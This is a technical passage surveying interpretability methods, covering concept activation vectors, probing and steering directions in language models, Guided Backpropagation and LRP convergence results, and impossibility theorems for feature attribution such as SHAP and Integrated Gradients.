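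Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two well-known image classifiers and found that red was important for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but "female" was also important for aprons. They then tested the method on photographs with captions that named the class, sometimes wrongly. A network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed whether it had relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. But the picture and the caption are probably easier to tell apart than most pairs of concepts.

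### When the weight vector points the wrong way

A CAV fitted in this way is a filter, so, like the weights of any linear model, it can differ from the concept's pattern. Suppose the concept adds (1, 0) to the activations of two units, while an unrelated distractor adds varying multiples of (1, 1). The weights are then proportional to (1, −1), as in the earlier linear example, so the CAV is about (0.71, −0.71).

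If the class score is the activation of the second unit, the true sensitivity is 0, because the concept doesn't change that activation. But the gradient of the score is (0, 1), and its dot product with the CAV is −0.71, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that the concept lowers the class score for every image.

The significance test would not detect this error. As long as the distractor varies in every random set, each repetition produces almost the same CAV and a score of 0, which is as far from 0.5 as possible. If the CAVs were scattered around the true direction, the sign would vary between repetitions and the average would be close to 0.5.

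In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) simulated a similar case and found that the sensitivity depended on the distractor's angle. They also proved that logistic regression without a penalty shrinks a unit's weight in proportion as that unit's activations grow, even though the concept's component for that unit grows with them. If the first unit's activations become 1,000 times larger, the concept becomes (1000, 0), but the weights become proportional to (0.001, −1), almost perpendicular to the concept. Rescaling the activations before fitting avoids this, though Pahde and colleagues say that people who fit CAVs commonly skip that step.

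### The difference of means

A classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues reverse this and predict each activation from the label:

aᵢ = pᵢ · t + bᵢ + residual

The label t is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. Least squares gives one slope pᵢ per unit, and together the slopes form the pattern-CAV:

p = cov[a, t] / var(t)

This is the formula for a linear unit's pattern, with the concept label in place of the unit's output. It becomes simpler because the label has only two values. Let q be the share of examples with the concept, μ₁ their mean activations, and μ₀ the mean activations of the rest. The variance of t is q(1 − q), and

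cov[a, t] = qμ₁ − q · (qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)

so p = μ₁ − μ₀. The pattern-CAV is simply the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. In the example, the distractor averages out and leaves (1, 0), so the sensitivity is correctly 0. The method needs no classifier and has no settings to tune.

The distractor averages out only if it is unrelated to the label. If most of the striped objects were photographed outdoors, the difference of means would include the outdoor background as well as the stripes. If the distractor in the example averages 0.5 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the difference is (1.5, 0.5), and the class score again appears to depend on the concept. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research.

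### Tests with planted concepts

To measure how well CAVs match the true direction, Pahde and colleagues needed images with and without a known concept. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in the Bone Age dataset. They also used FunnyBirds, which generates artificial birds, to create ten classes, each with one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. The other parts were random, so a network could recognise a class only by its defining part.

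For each image, the true direction was defined as the activations with the concept minus those without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets, pattern-CAVs were closer to this direction than CAVs from a support vector machine, the usual choice of classifier. The support vector machine's CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 showed the same trends.

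Pattern-CAVs align better partly because of how the test is designed. The average of the true directions is itself a difference of means, so a pattern-CAV should come close to it if the two sets of images are otherwise alike. The CAVs' performance in practice is more informative.

On FunnyBirds, each class's defining part should have a TCAV score far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the average distance from 0.5 was 0.5 with pattern-CAVs, the maximum possible, and smaller with CAVs from four kinds of classifier. For ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. Scores of 0 and 1 rate equally well on this measure, although 0 would mean that the defining part counted against its own class. The measure therefore tests whether a method detects a dependence, but not whether it gets the sign right.

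The other application was to make networks ignore the timestamps and the brightness. Pahde and colleagues trained each network further with a penalty on S(x)², the squared sensitivity to the CAV, and then tested it on images that all contained the artefact. The table gives the accuracy on these images:

| Network and artefact | No correction | Best classifier-based CAV | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
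| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Pattern-CAVs did best in five of the six cases, but they sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images, which fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for ResNet18 with timestamps. Their advantage was much smaller for artefacts already in the skin photographs. With plasters, for example, VGG16's accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.79 with the pattern-CAV and to 0.78 with the best alternatives. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.79 with the pattern-CAV. Pahde and colleagues caution that this evaluation was prone to error because they had to estimate where the artefacts were.

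They recommend classifier-based CAVs for detecting whether a concept is present. A pattern is better suited to changing the concept or measuring its effect.

### Probes and steering in language models

Researchers who study language models face the same choice between a filter and the difference of means. A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations, so its weights are a filter. Researchers can compare the two directions by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how its output changes.

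In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) similarly argued that when logistic regression is used to find a direction for truth, its weights tilt to avoid interference from unrelated features, unlike the difference of means.

They tested this on the LLaMA-2 models with statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", which the model had to label as true or false. They added each direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. An effect of 0 means that the model's answers did not change, and 1 means that it treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. The directions came from statements about cities and their negations:

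| Model and method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 13B, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 70B, logistic regression | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 70B, difference of means | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The two kinds of direction classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in the smaller model. *MURANO* (2026) repeated the difference-of-means experiment on the 13B model and obtained 0.88 and 0.98.

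*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model, with 144 training texts per concept. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

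| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the probe were equally good at detection, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. It still scored only 0.239 out of 2, and asking the model to include the concept worked far better. Sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels, may have scored low partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the features. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and describe features in *Steering LLMs?*, they came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning.

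These comparisons tested only the two extremes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also tested directions between them, using the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best linear classifier, and a large one gives a direction close to the difference of means. In the two-unit example with a distractor variance of 4, w is proportional to (4 + λ, −4). It therefore moves from (1, −1) when λ is near 0, through (1, −0.5) when λ is 4, towards (1, 0) as λ grows.

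Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Detection was best when λ was near the average variance within a class, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering had the largest effect when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance.

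For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two had about equal effects, and a direction between them had a 27% to 56% larger effect than the difference of means. That gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for fitting matched those used for steering. The conclusion that detection and steering work best with different directions is therefore better supported than any particular choice of λ.

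The quality of the output also needs checking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried to steer which of two conflicting instructions a model followed. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases had a success rate of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, reached 0.530. In another setting, the apparent success rate was 0.276, but 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops.

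### One direction for every context

A CAV represents a concept by the same direction for every input, but Marks and Tegmark found cases where this assumption fails. In one layer of the 13B model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction that did so for the negated statements. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but aligned in the 70B model.

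They suggest that another feature may be involved, such as how closely two words are associated. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in the true statement that Beijing is in China and in the false statement that it is not. A difference of means computed from only affirmative or only negated statements would mix association with truth, whereas using both kinds would tend to cancel the association. Probes trained on both did generalise better to other datasets. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes a similar concern, that a probe for truth might instead detect what people commonly believe.

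Even if a direction represents the concept correctly, its effect can depend on the input. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure a concept's presence by the total probability of words that express it. For a small step along a direction, they show that

change in probability ≈ σ(Δz) · σ(r) · corr(r, Δz)

Here Δz is the resulting change in the logits, and r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The three factors measure how much the step changes the output, how easily the concept's probability can change in this context, and whether the step favours the concept's words over others.

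If the concept's words have a total probability of 0.2, raising their logits by 0.1 increases that total by about 0.016. If they start at 0.001, the same change adds only 0.0001. This is one reason steering can fail even with a good direction. In experiments with 50 concepts and four language models, about 94.5% of the probability gained through steering went to words already in the top 2.5%, as long as the text stayed fairly fluent. The direction that best promoted a concept also varied considerably between contexts, and the same step could promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another.

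TCAV partly allows for this because it calculates S(x) separately for each image. But a TCAV score of 0.5 can mean either that the concept has no effect or that it strongly raises the class score for half the images and lowers it for the rest. The individual values of S(x) would distinguish these cases.

### Decodable and used

A concept is decodable if a probe can detect it in the activations, but later layers may not use it. Fitting a direction to labelled examples, whether with a probe or a difference of means, therefore can't show by itself that the network uses the concept. Steering and TCAV's gradient both test whether the direction influences the network's output.

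In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

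Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed it for 1%. The features that ranked highly only for the probe had a much larger effect on the probe's own reading.

Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so the larger effect of those features is unsurprising. The weak effect of the probe's own top features is more informative, but some of them may have been inactive. Features selected for activity as well as alignment with the probe changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for those selected for alignment alone. Some of the gap therefore came from choosing features by the probe's weights without considering the data.

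Shafran and Geva offer another explanation for the gap. They found that a model's output is sensitive to only a small share of the possible directions at any one input, equivalent to about 23 to 47 dimensions out of several thousand. Directions from differences of means had 26% more influence on the output than those from probes, and 90% more than random ones. When they trained probes restricted to the sensitive directions, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

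## Proofs about what modified backpropagation recovers

In a deep network, Guided Backpropagation usually produces a clean outline of the object in the photograph, and the outline hardly changes when the user selects a different class. Mathematical analysis explains why the outline is clean and why it depends so little on the class. A separate argument shows that several rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) lose information about the class for a different reason.

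### Guided Backpropagation in a random network

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyses an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the class scores. Each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

Let y be one patch of the image, wᵢ the i-th filter, and vᵢ the weight from that filter's activation at y to the chosen class. Guided Backpropagation gives the patch

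map(y) = Σᵢ ReLU(vᵢ) · mᵢ · wᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if the filter is active on y and 0 otherwise. Since vᵢ and wᵢ are independent, the average term in this sum is the average of ReLU(vᵢ), about 0.4c, multiplied by the average of mᵢwᵢ.

The average of mᵢwᵢ points in the same direction as the patch. A filter is active only if its component in that direction is positive, so these components add up. The perpendicular components cancel because each filter's mirror image is equally likely. If the patch is (1, 0), for example, the filters (2, 1) and (2, −1) are both active, and their average is (2, 0).

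With enough filters, the map for each patch is therefore close to a multiple of the patch itself, and adding up the overlapping patches approximately restores the image. The class makes no difference, because the positive weights of every class have the same average. The other two methods each lack one of the necessary averages:

| Method | Average upper weight | Average filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
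| Gradient | 0 | Along the patch | Noise |
| DeconvNet | About 0.4c | 0 | Noise |
| Guided Backpropagation | About 0.4c | Along the patch | The image |

The gradient keeps negative upper weights, which cancel the positive ones. DeconvNet discards the negative weights but includes inactive filters, which cancel the active ones.

The recovery is not quite exact. The average of mᵢwᵢ is 0.4c times the patch after it has been scaled to length 1, so a faint patch comes out as strong as a vivid one. The proof recovers the original image by assuming that all patches have the same length.

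A clear picture of a cat from this network can't show that the network has learned anything about cats. The picture also isn't the signal that back-projection methods were designed to find, because the recovered patch includes any distractors in the input.

### Small filters and max-pooling

The average is accurate only if there are many filters relative to the number of weights in each. Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected unit takes in the whole image, about 150,000 values for a typical photograph, so a fully connected layer would need far more units.

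They tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. A random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even when they shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave in much the same way. DeconvNet's backward pass usually returns each value to the position of an active filter, so the pooling positions supply most of the forward ReLU mask that DeconvNet otherwise omits. The match is imperfect because pooling can discard an active filter that has a stronger neighbour, and a neighbourhood may contain no active filter. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the odd textures in DeconvNet's images. When they added max-pooling to the random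 network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable picture instead of noise.

Adding layers changes little as long as the weights are random, because the backward signal reaching the lowest layer is still approximately a set of independent normal values with mean zero. The same averaging therefore applies.

### What training changes

The theorem does not cover trained weights, which are neither independent nor evenly spread over all directions. In a trained network, some patches activate no filter and disappear from the map. For example, first-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so smooth areas tend to drop out. Later layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery.

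Their explanation for why the class still doesn't matter is less rigorous. They picked two units in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 and found that the histograms of their weights were almost the same. From this they inferred that every unit in the layer would produce nearly the same picture, so any positive combination of units would too. But two units can have identical weight histograms even if their large weights are on completely different inputs.

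The experiments are more convincing. For each of 10,000 images, the researchers used each method to make maps for two random classes. The two gradient maps differed much more than the two from Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the trained network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the other two hardly changed.

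To see which layers shaped the Guided Backpropagation image, they loaded trained weights into VGG-16 one layer at a time, starting from the bottom. Each additional block of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background, but using trained rather than random weights in the fully connected layers made almost no difference. Guided Backpropagation therefore does reflect training, but mainly which information the convolutional layers pass on, rather than how the final layers use it.

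This kind of failure can also occur without random weights. In ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), one of the two networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used to criticize DeepLIFT, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet always assign zero attribution to x₂, even though x₂ can change the output. Both methods block the backward signal to x₂ because it is always negative.

### When every share is positive

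LRP's z-plus rule has no ReLU in its backward pass. Once the forward pass has fixed the activations, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the share of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i below it. Because the rule uses only positive contributions, no share is negative.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that long products of such matrices lose almost all information about where the relevance started. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The relevance for "cat" starts entirely on the first unit and the relevance for "dog" entirely on the second. The maps are then the two columns of the product:

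| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.09 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.0081 |
| 8 | (0.571, 0.429) | (0.571, 0.429) | 0.00007 |

After one layer, the ranking of the units for one class is the reverse of the ranking for the other. After two layers, the rankings are the same, and after eight, the maps for the two classes are practically identical.

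The reason is geometric. Each column of the product is a mixture, with positive weights, of the columns before it, so it must lie between them. Every further layer narrows the range of directions until only one remains. The product then has rank 1, which means that it can be written as c γᵀ for two vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any starting relevance v gives

c γᵀ v = (γ · v) c

which is always a multiple of c. The final layers can change the strength or sign of the map, but not its shape. Strength usually disappears as well, because people rescale maps before displaying them.

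The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of matrices that approaches a limit. It excludes limits that have a column of zeros or two perpendicular columns, because columns with no overlap may never mix. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated multiplying non-negative random matrices about the size of VGG-16's layers and found that the product converged exponentially. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical to within the computer's rounding error.

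Convolutional layers converge more slowly across the image because each filter mixes only nearby positions. A filter that covers one position mixes only the channels there, so relevance never moves to other positions. Larger filters overlap, so they spread relevance from one region to another over several layers.

### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues tested three trained networks on 200 images. One was a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, which is a collection of small photographs, and the other two were VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The researchers measured the similarity between two maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

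In one test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The two maps had an SSIM very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In another test, they replaced VGG-16's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The converging methods still produced nearly the same maps after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an LRP map, as the theory allows, so they also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher score. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

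These tests compare finished maps, so they don't show where the information disappears. Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC) to locate the loss. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors, propagated each vector back separately, and measured the cosine of the angle between them at each earlier layer. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors differ at most in length. They used five random vectors per image, for a total of 1,000 paths.

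| Method | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LRP z-plus, deep Taylor decomposition | Converges | Proof and measurement |
| PatternNet | Converges | Theoretical argument and measurement |
| PatternAttribution | Converges more slowly | Measurement |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = 1 | Converges | Measurement |
| LRP, α = 5 and β = 4 | Converges less on VGG-16 | Measurement |
| LRP-z, DeepLIFT | Does not converge | Measurement |

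Every modified rule reached a cosine of at least 0.99 except LRP-z, DeepLIFT and the α = 5 rule on VGG-16. The median cosine for z-plus was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network, so the problem isn't limited to very deep networks. The theorem doesn't cover the α = 2 rule, because that rule allows negative shares, but a few negative entries evidently don't prevent convergence. The α = 5 rule retained more information on VGG-16 but produced noisier maps.

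This is strong evidence that the rules discard most of what the final layers compute. But in convolutional layers, the researchers calculated the cosine separately at each position. A high value means that the mix of channels at that position no longer depends on the starting point, though the amount of relevance there still might.

That distinction matters for a common remedy, which uses LRP-z in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the maps from this combination change when the later weights change, but according to Sixt and colleagues, mostly whole regions get brighter or darker while the detail inside them stays the same. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, add that if the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the layers above it can only adjust the brightness on an 8 by 8 grid. Such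 a map can help locate an object, but its fine detail carries little information about the class. The remedy worked less well on ResNet-50, where the late convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions, so a few overlapping filters spread relevance across the whole image.

The convergence also depends on how many layers the relevance passes through. Maps for hidden units near the input involve multiplying only a few matrices, so different units can still produce different maps. The results count most against maps for class scores and units in late layers.

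### PatternNet, PatternAttribution and DeepLIFT

PatternNet's pattern for a filter w is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. Multiplying by Σ is one step of power iteration, which finds the direction of greatest variance by repeating that multiplication.

In the earlier linear example, the direction of greatest variance is about (0.75, 0.66). The filter (1, −1) is almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of 0.06, while the pattern (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.75. If units in a layer have different filters but the same inputs, their patterns all shift towards the direction of greatest variance and become more alike.

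Sixt and colleagues checked this by computing the singular values of VGG-16's pattern matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In almost every layer, the largest was more than six times the second largest, and a product of such matrices tends towards rank 1. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that some convergence might be desirable in PatternNet, which is meant to recover a signal direction. But if the direction is the same for every class, the result can't show which signal supported a particular answer.

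Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the matrices must converge for PatternAttribution, so they examined the singular values of successive layers instead. The dominant directions lined up more than they did for the ordinary weights. In the randomisation test, randomising the last layer changed the map's sign but otherwise left it much the same. This evidence comes from one set of patterns, and patterns fitted differently might converge more strongly or more weakly.

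DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because positive and negative contributions can influence each other. The version in these tests keeps separate totals for the two, but a negative contribution that passes through a negative weight joins the positive total, and one that passes through a positive weight stays negative. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange by passing each total only through weights of its own sign, the method converged, as their theory predicted. This result supports the loss of negative evidence as the cause more strongly than a comparison between unrelated methods could.

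SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM use the true gradient and don't have this problem, though they can fail in other ways.

### Whether a better derivation would help

Deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind z-plus and PatternAttribution, needs a reference point, called a root point, for each unit. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the result depends almost entirely on how the user chooses these points. If a root point stays fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the root. If it moves with the input, the formula includes the rate at which it moves, and the user can choose root points that justify any map.

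The Taylor argument also requires each root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, where the network's gradient is constant. Sixt and Landgraf tested this in a random three-layer network and found that it failed for every rule they tried. For one rule, only 38.7% of root points had the same gradient as the input. The rules therefore don't guarantee that the requirement holds, though a test on one small untrained network can't establish how often it fails in practice.

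In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove that the z, z-plus and alpha-beta rules all solve the same optimisation problem. Each rule preserves the total relevance at every hidden unit and divides it in the same proportions as a chosen reference, such as the unit's positive contributions. The rules differ only in this reference. The theorem doesn't determine which reference is right, and Gibaru and Nyiri say that it doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

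Of those three rules, only z-plus always produces relevance of a single sign, the property that leads to convergence. Gibaru and Nyiri also propose a rule that divides a unit's relevance between its positive and negative contributions, with a larger share going to the positive ones when the unit is more active. In a ReLU network, these shares are never negative either, so the rank-1 argument should also apply to this rule, despite its firmer mathematical basis.

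### Alignment with the input

Image recovery and rank-1 convergence are separate explanations for maps that look very similar. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that the two have a common cause. Guided Backpropagation, z-plus and the related method RectGrad all delete terms from the ordinary backward pass, which raises the dot product between the backward signal and the layer's activations. Zheng and colleagues call this deletion a negative filtering rule and measure alignment by the cosine between the final map and the input.

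They prove two theorems about networks with one hidden layer:

- If there are many random filters, spread evenly over all directions, any negative filtering rule approximately returns the input. This extends the result of Nie and colleagues to other rules and to weights that aren't normally distributed.
- If the filters are perpendicular and equally long, a backward signal proportional to the hidden activations gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as a signal with random entries does.

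They argue from the second theorem that a signal matching the activations in one layer produces a signal that better matches those in the layer below, so alignment increases layer by layer down to the pixels. Random weights in the upper layers don't interrupt this process, so randomising them barely changes the map.

The extension to deep networks is not fully proved. The second theorem compares perfect alignment with a random signal, but a real backward pass is usually somewhere in between. Its condition also conflicts with the first theorem's, since a layer can't have more perpendicular filters than inputs. And deleting negative terms doesn't always improve alignment. In the toy network at (4, 2), the gradient for "cat" is (2, 1), which points in the same direction as the input, while Guided Backpropagation gives (1, 3), whose cosine with the input is 0.71. That network has only two hidden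 units, but it shows that the effect depends on the weights as well as the rule.

Experiments on VGG-16 support the general trend. Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient rule with a modified one in a growing number of layers, starting from the top. Alignment rose as they did so, much more in a random network than in a trained one. The trained filters were less perpendicular and varied more in length, which may partly explain the difference.

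They also tried to show that their account predicts behaviour better than the earlier ones. When they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. They present this as evidence against rank-1 convergence, which they take to predict that no change to the upper layers would matter. But matrices that are mostly zeros are close to the cases the rank-1 theorem excludes, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

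In another test, they started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its positive activations. The two maps were the same when the pass started from high layers. This fits the alignment account, but for z-plus it would also follow from rank-1 convergence. The two accounts are compatible, and the experiments don't clearly favour either.

### Information used or information available

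Zheng and colleagues use their theory to defend the maps. They argue that a modified rule shows the input information the network used in its decision, and that critics are wrong to treat the result as importance scores. If so, the maps should be insensitive to the final layers, because those layers work with information that earlier layers have already selected.

In a trained network, the maps omit background that the convolutional layers have filtered out, so a researcher could use them to see what information reaches the final layers. But those layers don't necessarily use all of it. If they ignored an object completely, a map that doesn't depend on them could still highlight it.

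Sixt and Landgraf trained a network that answered questions about pictures of simple coloured objects with 93.47% accuracy, then made 1,000 z-plus maps. The maps highlighted the object that the question was about, which seems to support the defence. The maps also changed with the question, because this network combines the question with the image features before its final layers. But the map for a wrong answer looked the same as the map for the right one, so the maps could show where the network had found relevant material, but not why it answered "cube" instead of "sphere".

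To test their interpretation, Zheng and colleagues fed the maps back into a network as images. If aᵢ is the i-th input to the last layer and vᵢ its weight for the chosen class, their score is

S = 1 − ( Σᵢ |vᵢaᵢ* − vᵢaᵢ| ) / ( Σᵢ |vᵢaᵢ| )

where the star marks values obtained from the map instead of the photograph. A score near 1 means that the map alone produces almost the same evidence for the class.

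The researchers used Guided Backpropagation on a CIFAR-10 network with 92.47% accuracy. The images' scores fell into two groups, and the network was correct more often on the higher-scoring group. They also trained networks with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that force a particular answer. The map was enough to reproduce the decision for two kinds of backdoor, but not for two others, in which the trigger depended on the rest of the image or distorted it.

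The test shows that a map can retain the information needed for a decision, but not that it omits the rest, because an exact copy of the original photograph would score a perfect 1. This is a serious weakness when testing methods suspected mainly of copying the input.

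## Proofs about what attributions cannot establish

Integrated Gradients uses the true gradient, so it avoids the loss of class information that affects several modified backward passes. But even when a method computes its scores exactly as intended, they may not show what the user wants to know, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods cannot guarantee an answer to such questions. Related theorems concern activation maximisation and rankings of correlated inputs.

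### Completeness, linearity and SHAP

The theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, or its average output over several baselines. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the contribution that its own function would give it alone.

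Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, describe as by far the most widely used explanation method in science. SHAP measures how much the output changes when an input joins a set of inputs that are already present, and averages this over all possible sets:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

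Here d is the number of inputs and S is any set of inputs that excludes i. The value v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S keep their values and the others take values from the data.

In the toy network at (4, 1), with absent inputs set to zero, x₁ raises the cat score by 3 if added first and by 7 if added second, so its SHAP value is their average, 5. The input x₂ changes the score by −1 if added first and by 3 if added second, so its SHAP value is 1. The two SHAP values add up to 6, the difference between the score of 5 and the all-zero score of −1.

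This version of SHAP fills in absent inputs independently of the present ones. The theorem does not cover the conditional version, which draws absent inputs from their distribution given the present ones.

### Two functions with the same attribution

If a model has only one input, completeness fixes its contribution. Take these two functions at x = 2, with a baseline of 0:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 2x − 4 · ReLU(x − 1.5)

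f and g both equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so every complete method gives x a contribution of 2 for both. But if x rises to 2.25, f rises to 2.25 and g falls to 1.5. Adding a second input variable doesn't distinguish them, because linearity means that x₁ still gets 2 in both f(x₁) + x₂ and g(x₁) + x₂.

Suppose a user sees the contribution of 2 and has to say whether a small increase in x would raise the output. Any rule that answers "yes" with probability q must do so for both f and g, so it is right with probability q for f and 1 − q for g. A rule that is right at least 80% of the time for every model whose output rises is therefore right at most 20% of the time for some model whose output falls. In this sense, a complete and linear method does no better than random guessing, because a coin that lands on "yes" 80% of the time offers the same guarantee.

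The argument extends to other questions about behaviour near an input if two conditions hold. First, the class of possible models must contain models with each of the behaviours in question near the input, and with values farther away that make their attributions equal. Second, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the region near the input. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet the first condition, and ReLU networks compute such functions. Linear models do not meet it. If the user knows that the model is linear, a contribution of 2 over a distance of 2 means that the slope is 1 everywhere.

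The gradient is not a complete method, and it does distinguish the two functions, since it is 1 for f and −2 for g. It correctly predicts which way the output moves when the input change is small enough, but doesn't show how small the change has to be.

The theorem rules out using the attribution alone as proof of what would happen if an input changed. It doesn't show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients perform at chance on the networks people usually train, since g was built as a counterexample.

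### Recourse and spurious features

Recourse, which means telling people how they could get a better decision, needs such proof. Suppose x is an applicant's income and the output is a credit score. Under g, income has an attribution of 2, but a higher income would lower the score. A positive attribution therefore can't justify advising the applicant to earn more.

Another is the search for spurious features, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, which a model should not use. A model that ignores x gives it a contribution of 0. But so does

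h(x) = 2x − 4 · ReLU(x − 1)

at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, although its slope there is −2. An auditor who took the zero as a clean result would miss the dependence.

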